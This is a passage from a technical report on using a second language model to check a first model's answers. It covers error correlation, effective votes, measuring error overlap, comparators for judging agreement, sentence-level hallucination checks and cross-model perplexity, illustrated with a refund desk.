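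Models can also share wrong answers at a high rate in professional subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions partly explain this. A few referred to a document that the prompt did not include, though real questions in a law office also arrive with documents missing. In one, the correct option was "none of the above", which models tended to pass over for something more concrete.

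A simple agreement rate can't reveal this kind of overlap, because accurate models agree on all the answers they both get right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy already agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It starts from the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. For each question, this is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities, and the measure averages it over all questions. It then subtracts the agreement to expect from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$, and rescales:

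$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If models 1 and 2 give the correct option average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and every question has $m$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

where the first term covers agreement on the right option and the second covers chance agreement on a wrong one. For a service that reveals only the chosen option, that option gets probability 1 and the others 0. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they really agree on 75%, then $\kappa_p$ is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28. Zero means that the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and 1 means complete agreement.

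Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### Effective votes

Many of the 2026 studies deal with panels of *judges*, which are models that assess text, for example by choosing the better of two replies. They express overlap as a correlation. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the error correlation is

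$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The value of $r$ is 0 when the two models' errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same requests. For the models in the leap-day example, $r$ is 0.25.

A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into a number of *effective votes*. The average of $k$ measurements with correlation $r$ varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones, namely

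$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Two models with $r = 0.5$ are worth 2/1.5, or 1.33 votes. Ten models with $r = 0.21$ are worth 10/2.89, or about 3.5. A panel of any size is worth at most $1/r$ votes, so with $r = 0.5$, even hundreds of models are worth no more than two.

The ten-model figure comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who gave five small open-weight models two prompts each. They warn that the figure of 3.5 effective votes measures how much information the panel holds and does not predict how accurate its majority will be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, and the panel was worth only 2.2 votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used three sets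 of similar questions and found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes.

In Kohli's data, all nine models gave the right label on 290 of 1,000 items, and all nine gave a wrong label on 51. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of those 51 items, they chose the same wrong label. Unanimous answers were therefore right 290 times out of 319, or 90.9%, whereas unanimous answers from nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost always have been right.

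The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the right label was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included items that divided them. Some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a sizeable minority of people would defend. Even so, when all nine answers agreed, they matched the majority label less often than most people would guess.

### The case for trusting agreement

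*LLMs as a Jury*, whose low-cost panel the previous section described, makes the strongest argument on the other side. Errors may well be correlated, but agreement can still be excellent evidence if wrong answers scatter. *LLMs as a Jury* (July 2026) separates the two effects in a small mathematical model. Each problem has a difficulty, drawn at random from a distribution whose spread reproduces the measured correlation $r$. This is the same kind of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. A model that fails then gives one particular attractive wrong answer with probability $s$, and otherwise gives a wrong answer of its own. For two models with error rate $e$, the chance of a shared wrong answer works out as

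$$s^2\,\bigl[e^2 + r\,e(1-e)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the chance that both models are wrong, and $s^2$ is the chance that both then give the attractive answer. With $e = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, the bracket is 5.5%. The models then share a wrong answer on 3.5% of requests if $s$ is 0.8, but on only 0.5% if $s$ is 0.3. So the check can be poor or very good at the same error correlation.

A panel of four models from different developers gave unanimous answers on 85% of 500 competition mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. All four gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of the problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they did so on 3%, and their unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they shared a wrong answer on 14% of the questions, and their unanimous answers were right 70% of the time.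 The shared errors on GPQA came from conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

Agreement also predicted whether generated programs worked. Programs passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs behaved identically on a set of trial inputs, and 52.9% of the time when they didn't.

The largest advantage over asking one model repeatedly, 20 percentage points on a mathematics competition, is based on only 30 problems. The accuracies on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are surprisingly low for models of this class, so the test conditions may have held the models back. The formula for the panel predicts its accuracy to within about three percentage points on average, without any adjustment to improve the fit, but $e$, $r$ and $s$ must first be measured on questions with known answers.

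The sceptical studies, including those by Kohli and by Manrique and colleagues, mostly test whether a panel's vote beats its best member. A refund desk using two models needs to know whether the answers they agree on are more reliable than the rest. The vote of the 15 models on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *LLMs as a Jury* also acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. But a two-model check involves no vote, so a weaker second model can cause false alarms but can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Agreed answers were more reliable even in Kohli's panel, where unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel's majority answers.

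For classification, a practitioner's figures fall between the two camps. He had 11 inexpensive models sort customer-service messages into categories such as billing, refunds and order changes. A single model was wrong about 14% of the time, and two models were both wrong about 4% of the time. That is twice the 2% expected if their errors were independent, but still far below 14%. The second model was also wrong on roughly two in seven of the first model's errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. Comparing the two answers would miss errors on fewer than 4% of messages, because two wrong models sometimes choose different categories.

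Agreement between two models is most trustworthy when many wrong answers are possible and no single mistake is especially likely. This is often true of long calculations. It is less true of refund dates. Many wrong dates are possible, but counting the purchase day as day one is an easy mistake, and two models that both make it will give the same wrong date.

### Why more accurate models make more similar errors

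Kim and colleagues found that accuracy strongly predicted how often two models made the same mistakes. On Helm, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often in cases where both were wrong. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 7, and having the same underlying architecture added 8.

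Hossain and colleagues found the pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, chose the better reply 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the models shared errors at 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why better models' errors are more correlated. Better models get more of the easy questions right, so their remaining errors should be concentrated on the hard ones, which should raise the correlation by the Eckhardt and Lee argument. But Goel and colleagues saw only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the leading models hardly changed on one test set and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. However, they based their measure of difficulty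 on the small models, and a question can be hard for a large model for other reasons.

Training may explain part of it, since developers train models on much of the same text and use similar methods to teach them to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models further on preferences between replies, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The experiment used only 100 training steps on about 200 examples, so it is weak evidence about full-scale training.

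Another possible cause, which Kim and colleagues point out, is that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and may attract the more accurate models. A model that applies only part of a tax rule could give almost any figure, while two models that apply the rule correctly but miss the same exception will give the same figure. Faulty answer keys would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and accurate models will both give the right answer more often. Nobody has yet established how much each of these causes contributes.

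### Options for the second model

The cheapest option is to use the same model with a different prompt. It needs no second contract, and the desk's data goes to only one company. It can also expose errors that depend on wording, such as a habit of picking the first option in a list. But the evidence for it is weak. On all six sets of questions in Chejarla's tests, the same model with a different prompt repeated more of the first run's errors than another developer's model did. Hossain and colleagues tested judges on one set of paired replies and found that two judges' errors were as strongly correlated when their prompts differed in style as when the style was the same.

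A model of a different size from the same developer is a better check than a second run of the same model. *LLMs as a Jury* reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the model, and changing the developer added relatively little. A second model from the same developer is a reasonable compromise for a desk that can't send customer data to another company.

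Choosing a second model from another developer is the usual recommendation and a sensible default, but it is little guarantee of different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same options, Claude Opus 4.5 ended up in a group with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also helps to check which model a product is built on, since NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron, for example, is a modified version of Meta's Llama.

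A much weaker second model looks attractive if correlation is the only criterion. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of one leading model and one small open-weight model had an error correlation of only 0.07, which made their two votes worth 1.87 independent votes. Li and colleagues found that the most accurate models did not make the best panels of five or seven. Replacing one or two of the top six models with models ranked 15th to 32nd made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

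For a check with only two models, however, the low correlation is misleading. Take a first model that is wrong on 8% of choices between two replies. The second model is either equally accurate with a correlation of 0.56, or wrong 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.07. These are close to the averages that Hossain and colleagues report. Per thousand requests, the correlation formula gives:

| Second model | First model's errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Agreed answers that are wrong |
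|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 32 | 48 | 32 | 5.1% |
| Much weaker | 44 | 36 | 304 | 5.5% |

The weaker model catches 12 more errors but raises 272 more false alarms. Agreement with it is also slightly weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a slightly larger share of the agreed answers is wrong. It disagrees often because it is often wrong, so most of its disagreements don't indicate an error by the first model. When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. If there were many possible wrong answers, the weaker model would rarely repeat the first model's mistake and would miss fewer errors, but the reviewer would still face about 300 false alarms.

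If the roles are reversed, the checker is much stronger than the first model. The two models disagree on the same 348 requests, but now 304 of the disagreements are errors by the first model and only 44 are false alarms. Using the stronger model alone, however, would leave just 80 errors and require no reviews. Unless the desk has a reason to keep the weaker model's answers, it should use the stronger model as the first model and look for a checker of similar accuracy whose errors overlap less with the first model's.

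### Measuring the overlap on one's own requests

Published correlations between models' errors range from 0.07 to 0.6 depending on the models and the task, so a desk should measure its own candidates before signing a contract. It should give every candidate the same sample of real requests with known answers.

The refund desk already has such a sample. Of its 100 requests, the first model got 10 wrong and the second got 11 wrong (5 on its own and 6 together with the first). With independent errors, the expected number of double errors is 10 × 11 / 100, or 1.1. The desk observed 6. Nogueira and colleagues give a formula for how far such a count would vary by chance. If two models fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ requests, the variance of the overlap is

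$$\frac{F_1 F_2 (T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

The variance here is 0.89, so the standard deviation is 0.94. The observed number of shared errors is about five standard deviations above the expected number, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The error correlation is 0.049/0.094, or 0.52, which makes the two models together worth about 1.3 effective votes.

The desk should also count the double errors in which both models gave the same date, here 4 of the 6. If another candidate had been wrong on the same 6 requests but had matched the first model's date only once, its correlation would be just as high, but the check would miss one error instead of four. Candidates are therefore better compared by how often they repeat a wrong answer ($c$) and how often they agree with a right one ($g$), as defined in the previous section, than by correlation. A low $c/g$ makes agreement stronger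 evidence that the answer is right, and a high $g$ keeps false alarms down.

Ten errors are too few to settle the choice, because 4 repeated errors out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The number of errors by the first model limits the precision, so a desk with a 10% error rate needs about a thousand requests to observe a hundred errors. Testing each candidate on requests that the first model is already known to have got wrong may save work. That gives $c$ quickly, and a smaller ordinary sample can supply $g$.

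The known answers need to come from a source other than a model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because they got credit for any error they shared with the model that supplied the key. A desk that measured overlap this way would miss the shared errors it was looking for.

Public data can narrow the choice first. Some leaderboards publish each model's answer to every question, so anyone can compute the overlap between two models' answers without paying for calls. A pair like text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 would stand out. Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies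 in pairs, much as a zip program would. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. They corrected for how often each character occurs, then compared the result with the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate tests.

Pairs whose texts had less in common shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, error overlap fell from 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the least similar fifth. Differences in meaning alone did not predict error overlap, which was 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other. The relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and meaning. The method can therefore help to draw up a shortlist, but it can't replace a test on the desk's own requests.

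## Deciding when two differently worded answers agree

Anyone counting how often a second model repeats an error or confirms a right answer must first decide when two answers are the same. This is easy for dates in a fixed format. Otherwise, it depends on what the answer is for. "2000" and "1 January 2000" agree if a clerk needs the year a customer opened an account, but not if the clerk needs the day a 25-year guarantee began, because "2000" doesn't include the day.

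It also matters which model gave the more detailed answer. If the first model answers "1 January 2000" and the second answers "2000", the second has confirmed the year but not the day, and the desk may act on a day that nothing else supports. If the first answers "2000" and the second answers "1 January 2000", the second has confirmed everything the desk will use. The desk should decide in advance which part of an answer it will act on and how precise that part must be.

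### Tolerances, wildcards and groups

Exact equality is *transitive*, which means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Rules that allow some difference between answers usually are not. With a tolerance of one euro, €100.00 matches €100.80 and €100.80 matches €101.60, but €100.00 does not match €101.60. Chejarla's date rule, which treats a missing month or day as a wildcard, is not transitive either. "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other.

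This is harmless with two answers, since there is only one comparison to make. With three or more, it affects any method that sorts answers into groups, such as semantic entropy. Chejarla's grouping takes the answers in the order the model produced them, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and opens a new group if none matches. The same answers can therefore give a different result in a different order. If "2000" comes first, both full dates join its group, so the entropy is zero and the model appears perfectly consistent. If 1 January comes first, 2 February opens a group of its own and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

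Chejarla's three-answer procedure avoids grouping because it compares each checking answer only with the first model's. But it can return "agree" even if the two checking answers contradict each other, as it would if the first model answered "2000" and the other two answers were the two full dates. None of his test questions used a date field, so it is unknown how often this would happen in practice. His very small tolerance for numbers never caused such a conflict in his data.

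Rounding every answer before comparing them restores transitivity. A program can round each amount to whole euros or reduce each date to its year, then test for equality. However, some nearly identical values then no longer match. €100.49 becomes €100 and €100.51 becomes €101, while 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 become 1999 and 2000.

### When correct programs disagree

The designers of N-version systems faced the same kind of boundary. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee that separately written programs will decide consistently when their decisions depend on comparing numbers of limited precision. The programs may round differently, and near a threshold a tiny difference can lead them to different decisions.

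Two programs can follow the same specification and still give different answers. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for any discount above 30%, and a customer is entitled to discounts of 10% and 20%. A program that works in whole percentages gets 30 and approves the sale. A program that stores the discounts as binary floating-point numbers gets 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, which exceeds 0.3, so it requires a manager's approval.

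A tolerance in the final comparator doesn't help, because the outputs are now "approve" and "call the manager", which have nothing in common. A tolerance inside each program only moves the boundary. If both programs ignore any excess below 0.0001, they can still disagree when one computes a total slightly above 0.3001 and the other computes it as slightly below.

Two language models can calculate nearly the same number and still reach opposite decisions. If the terms give a full refund to customers who have used less than half of their allowance, one model may work with 49.96% and grant the refund while another rounds to 50% and refuses it. Having both models return the figure as well as the decision helps, because a reviewer who sees 49.96% next to 50% will immediately recognise a borderline case.

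### From matching words to judging meaning

The simplest comparator for text is *normalised exact match*. Chejarla's procedure uses this rule, which matches "The Nile" with "nile" but separates "Yale" from "Yale University". The rule can also match answers that differ. A program that deletes punctuation turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so doses need a rule for numbers instead of one for text.

Whole sentences rarely match exactly. One alternative is *embedding similarity*. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the two lists, the usual measure of similarity is

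$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and the comparator reports agreement if the result is above a chosen threshold. This can match "The last day to claim is 2 March" with "She can ask for her money back until 2 March", which share few words. But "The last day to claim is 1 March" differs from the first sentence by a single character and will probably score at least as high. Embeddings are good at detecting a change of topic, while the errors that matter to a refund desk usually leave the topic unchanged.

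*Two-way entailment* is stricter. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A model trained to recognise entailment checks the two answers in both orders, and the comparator reports agreement only if each entails the other. Many versions of semantic entropy use this test to form their groups. The test handles differences of precision well, because "1 January 2000" entails "2000" but not the reverse. A desk that needs only the year can accept entailment in one direction.

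The test goes wrong when one answer contains a harmless addition. "You can claim until 2 March by post or email" entails "You can claim until 2 March", but the shorter answer does not entail the longer one, so the comparator reports a disagreement even though both answers give the same date. The 72% accuracy of Kohli's panel on partly divisive items suggests that entailment is also harder to judge than it looks. And since the model judges each pair separately, it may find that answer A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but that A disagrees with C.

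The most flexible way to compare two answers is to use another language model as a judge. The judge reads the request and both answers, then decides whether they agree for a stated purpose. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with a few worked examples in the prompt. In the paper's example about Argentina's World Cup victories, the judge accepted "World Cup" and "FIFA World Cup" as the same, and correctly rejected "1978, 1986 and 2006" as a match for "1978, 1986 and 2022".

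However, a judge is a third model and can make errors too. To match "30 days, starting on 1 February" with "until 2 March 2026", it has to count the days. If it miscounts by one, it will report a disagreement between two equivalent answers. It may also accept "until 1 March 2026" as a match, so that the check misses an error the second model's answer exposed.

Small models seem particularly unreliable as judges. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) had models answer trivia questions several times and withhold their answer if the versions disagreed. With this check, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 55.5% to 14.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 63.5% to 32.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, but by only about four points for Gemma-3-4B. They observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to check consistency reliably, and suggested that a more capable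 judge may be necessary. Some correct answers may also have been withheld because the versions really did disagree, since the models sampled at a temperature of 1.

It makes sense to use these comparators in sequence. Exact match takes almost no compute and rarely treats different answers as the same if its rule suits the field, so the desk can accept its matches and send only the remaining pairs to a judge. Better still, the desk can ask both models to end with the date in a fixed format, so that very few pairs will need the judge.

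### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography or a research report contains dozens of statements, and a single verdict on two such texts conveys little. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, describe a method called FINCH-ZK that checks the first model's answer sentence by sentence. ("Zero-knowledge" here means that the method consults no outside sources.)

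The method rewords the request in several ways and collects sample answers from several models. A judge then compares each sentence of the first answer with each sample. It assigns 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts the sentence, and 0.5 if it does neither. The sentence's score is a weighted average of these values, and the method flags the whole answer if it classes any sentence as contradicted.

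In one example, the first model wrote eleven sentences about the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The method flagged only the third, which incorrectly said that his doctorate was from Berkeley (it was from Brandeis University). A comparator that judged the two biographies as a whole could easily have missed that error.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi tested the method on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the false statements. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged items that really were wrong, and *recall*, the share of wrong items that the method flagged. F1 combines the two:

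$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For single sentences, the method had a precision of 45.8%, a recall of 53.1% and an F1 of 49.2%, so more than half of the sentences it flagged were correct, and it missed almost half of the false ones. For whole answers, precision was 83.8%, recall 53.2% and F1 65.1%. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares a model's answer with further samples from the same model, had F1 scores of 46.8% for sentences and 62.0% for whole answers. The paper also reports a gain of 39% over GPT-4 judging each sentence without samples, but that baseline comes from a 2023 study, and the newer method uses newer models.

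In this test, which changed one component at a time, the choice of comparator mattered more than whether the answers came from one model or several. Drawing all the samples from one model instead of several lowered F1 for whole answers by 3 points, to 62.0%. Replacing the original judge with Llama 4 Scout raised F1 by 11 points, to 76.3%, as recall rose to 80.5% and precision fell to 72.5%. Having the judge compare whole answers instead of sentences reduced recall to 31.6%. It may therefore be a mistake to spend much more time selecting a second model than choosing the comparator.

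The method is expensive because it judges each sentence against each sample, so eleven sentences and ten samples require 110 judgements. On a set of science questions, an answer from Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 1 cent and the full check cost 35 cents. With three samples and a judge that assessed all the sentences in one call, the check cost 8 cents.

Sentence-by-sentence checking also can't flag a condition missing from the first answer, such as a requirement to keep the receipt, because it tests only what that answer contains. To catch omissions, the desk would have to split the second answer too and look for each of its claims in the first.

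Two long answers may also make different points, so that many sentences in one have no counterpart in the other. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by turning each key fact into a question. A program picks out names, dates and numbers, a small model writes a question for each, and a language model answers the questions without seeing the original text. The judge then compares each new answer with the original fact. On one question set, the method needed an average of 3.8 model calls per answer, and questions about randomly chosen words did almost as well as questions about names and dates.

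The method can still flag an answer because of a detail nobody asked about. One question was which White House office building was once called the State, War, and Navy Building. The model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, when it was actually built from 1871 to 1888. The method flagged the whole paragraph. That warning is useful to a reader who plans to publish the paragraph, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants only the name.

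### Running two programs on the same inputs

When both answers are computer programs, their text hardly matters, because one program may use a loop and another a library function to do the same job. The natural way to compare them is to run both on the same inputs and see whether the outputs match. Software engineers used this technique long before language models existed. Vouk (1990) examined it in *Using Back-to-Back Testing for a Regression Test and Porting* as a way to test programs that engineers had changed or moved to another system.

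The method recognises equivalent programs even when their code looks different, and a difference in outputs gives the reviewer a specific input to investigate. But it shows agreement only on the inputs tested. Suppose one refund program handles leap years and another treats every February as having 28 days. They return the same deadline for every purchase in 2026 and 2027. For a purchase on 31 January 2028, the correct program returns 1 March and the other returns 2 March. Even a thousand test purchases from 2026 would miss the fault that this one date reveals.

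False alarms are possible here too. If the request did not specify an order, two programs may list the same customers in different orders. They may also round differently, which brings back the consistent comparison problem. The output therefore needs its own rule for what counts as equal, as a date or a sentence does.

### Automatic scores and people's judgements

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested how well automatic comparators match people's judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. Three small models answered 100 prompts ten times each. Half of the prompts were questions about short stories, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers had 2,976 people each rate the similarity of five pairs of answers on a six-point scale.

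They then compared the average ratings with four automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, and the Universal Sentence Encoder compares embeddings of whole texts. They judged each score by its rank correlation with the ratings, which is 1 if the score puts the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Overall, the correlations ranged only from 0.71 for BERTScore to 0.75 for the sentence encoder, so counting shared words and phrases did about as well as comparing embeddings.

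The type of prompt mattered more than the type of score. The correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 for Llama's answers to the story questions and from 0.60 to 0.70 for its answers to real-world prompts. Developers who test a comparator on tidy questions will probably overestimate how well it works on their users' requests.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how consistent each answer was with the other nine answers to the same prompt. Here the sentence encoder reached a correlation of about 0.8, higher than semantic entropy's. A combination of 16 figures computed from the model's own token probabilities did equally well without comparing texts.

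A correlation of 0.75 doesn't give a comparator's error rate, which also depends on where the comparator draws the line between "same" and "different". The pairs also came from one model answering repeatedly, and two different models may vary more in style. Even a score that matched the ratings perfectly could fail at the refund desk, because people may reasonably rate two sentences as very similar even though one has 1 March and the other has 2 March. The raters' agreement with each other was only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, after the researchers had removed the highest and lowest rating for each pair.

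The desk can test its own comparator with little effort. Someone who knows what the answers are for labels a few hundred real pairs as the same or different, without needing to know which answers are correct. The desk then counts how many equivalent pairs the comparator marks as different and how many different pairs it marks as the same.

### The cost of a comparator's mistakes

Small error rates in the comparator can cause a surprising number of false alarms. Suppose the first model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 requests. The second model repeats 20 of these errors and gives a different answer in the other 30 cases. Of the first model's 950 right answers, the second matches 900. A perfect comparator would raise 80 alarms, 30 of which (38%) would be real errors. Now suppose the comparator splits 5% of equivalent pairs and merges 8% of different ones:

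| First model | Second model | Pairs | Alarms, perfect comparator | Alarms, imperfect comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | equivalent | 900 | 0 | 45 |
| right | different | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| wrong | equivalent | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | different | 30 | 30 | 27.6 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 80 | 119.6 |

The reviewer now gets about 120 alarms, and only about 29 of them (24%) are real errors. The reviewer has 50% more work and finds slightly fewer mistakes. One real error is found only by luck, because both models gave the same wrong answer and the comparator mistakenly marked their answers as different.

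Splitting causes most of the harm because 920 of the pairs are equivalent and only 80 are different. Each percentage point of splitting adds about nine alarms, almost all of them false, while each point of merging hides 0.3 real errors. Splitting takes up the reviewer's time, but a merge that hides an error is more serious because the desk then acts on a wrong answer that the second model had contradicted.

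The example assumes that the comparator's mistakes are random, which is probably too optimistic. A comparator is most likely to merge answers that are nearly the same, and wrong answers are often close to the correct one. Suppose the second model contradicts an error in 30 pairs, and the comparator merges half of them because the dates differ by only one day. The desk would then lose 15 detections instead of 2.4. The sample of labelled pairs should therefore include many whose answers differ only slightly.

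### Requests with more than one acceptable answer

When a question has more than one right answer, disagreement between the models is not evidence of an error, so even a perfect comparator will produce useless alarms. Asked for a desert animal, one model may name a camel and the other a scorpion. Two good holiday plans, summaries or pieces of career advice may have hardly a sentence in common.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect of such requests on 16 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one correct answer. The second had several correct answers and asked for any one of them, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They made the third by removing so much context from the first that nobody could answer it without clarification.

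Their measure starts from the accuracy of the answers that remain after a method has rejected the most uncertain ones. A value of 1 means that the method rejects answers as well as a perfect ranking would, and 0 means that it does no better than rejecting answers at random. The table gives averages over five models for three of the methods:

| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
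|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Number of different meanings among the samples | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on both kinds of harder question. Goloburda and colleagues did not test a two-model check, but the same problem should affect it, since it also treats variation between answers as a warning.

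They also found that ambiguous questions and questions with several correct answers cause opposite failures. When several answers are correct, the sampled answers differ even though each may be right. Ambiguity can make answers look too consistent. *MAQA* (2024) gives the example "Which religion has the highest population in Africa?", where the answer depends on the source and the year. The models tended to settle on one interpretation and gave similar answers with confidence, even when told in the prompt that the question had more than one answer. If two models adopt the same interpretation, their agreement doesn't show that the customer may have meant something else.

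In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty? (2025)*, a second model reads a set of conflicting answers and labels the cause of the conflict as an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the uncertainty in cases labelled ambiguous, but had little effect where knowledge was missing. A desk could use that distinction to send unclear requests back to the customer and gaps in knowledge to someone who can look up the answer.

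*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a signal for ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty scores. Its models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many businesses won't have. The study covers only English text.

The desk can also change what it compares. When a question has several acceptable answers, it can ask the second model to list them all and check whether the first model's answer is on the list. For plans, it can check each one against the customer's budget and dates instead of comparing them with each other. For summaries or advice, it can flag only contradictions and ignore points that appear in just one answer. The check will then miss omissions, but two good summaries of the same document nearly always omit different things.

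### Scoring the second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana's method needs no comparator, because the second model only reads the first model's answer. If $p_t$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, the *cross-model perplexity* is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

The second model's perplexity on an answer is 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.2. If the last probability falls to 0.02, the perplexity rises to about 4.1. In Gorbett and Jana's illustration, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, and the high perplexity correctly signals an error, since the year was 1941.

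The perplexity score tends to be higher in the cases a two-model check is meant to catch, where only the first model is wrong. In one pair of models on MMLU, average perplexity was about nine times as high in those cases as in the others, while the first model's own uncertainty hardly varied. Perplexity also did much better than asking the second model whether the answer was correct. Its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.749, compared with 0.518 for asking, which is barely above chance.

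Differences in wording still affect the score. If the second model would most likely write "2 March 2026" and the first model's answer is "2026-03-02", the second model may assign a low probability to the first token, and the score penalises the format instead of the date. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness. Their alternative, *cross-model entropy*, measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. It is less sensitive to wording and did better on trivia questions with a supporting text, with an AUROC of 0.759 compared with 0.679 for perplexity.

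Another problem is that the formula averages over all the tokens, so one wrong token has little effect on a long answer's score. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one wrong digit has a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if all 100 tokens have a probability of 0.9. In a chain of reasoning, an early mistake can also make the later steps look likely, because they follow from it. Both effects may help explain why the method did so much worse than comparing final answers on arithmetic problems.

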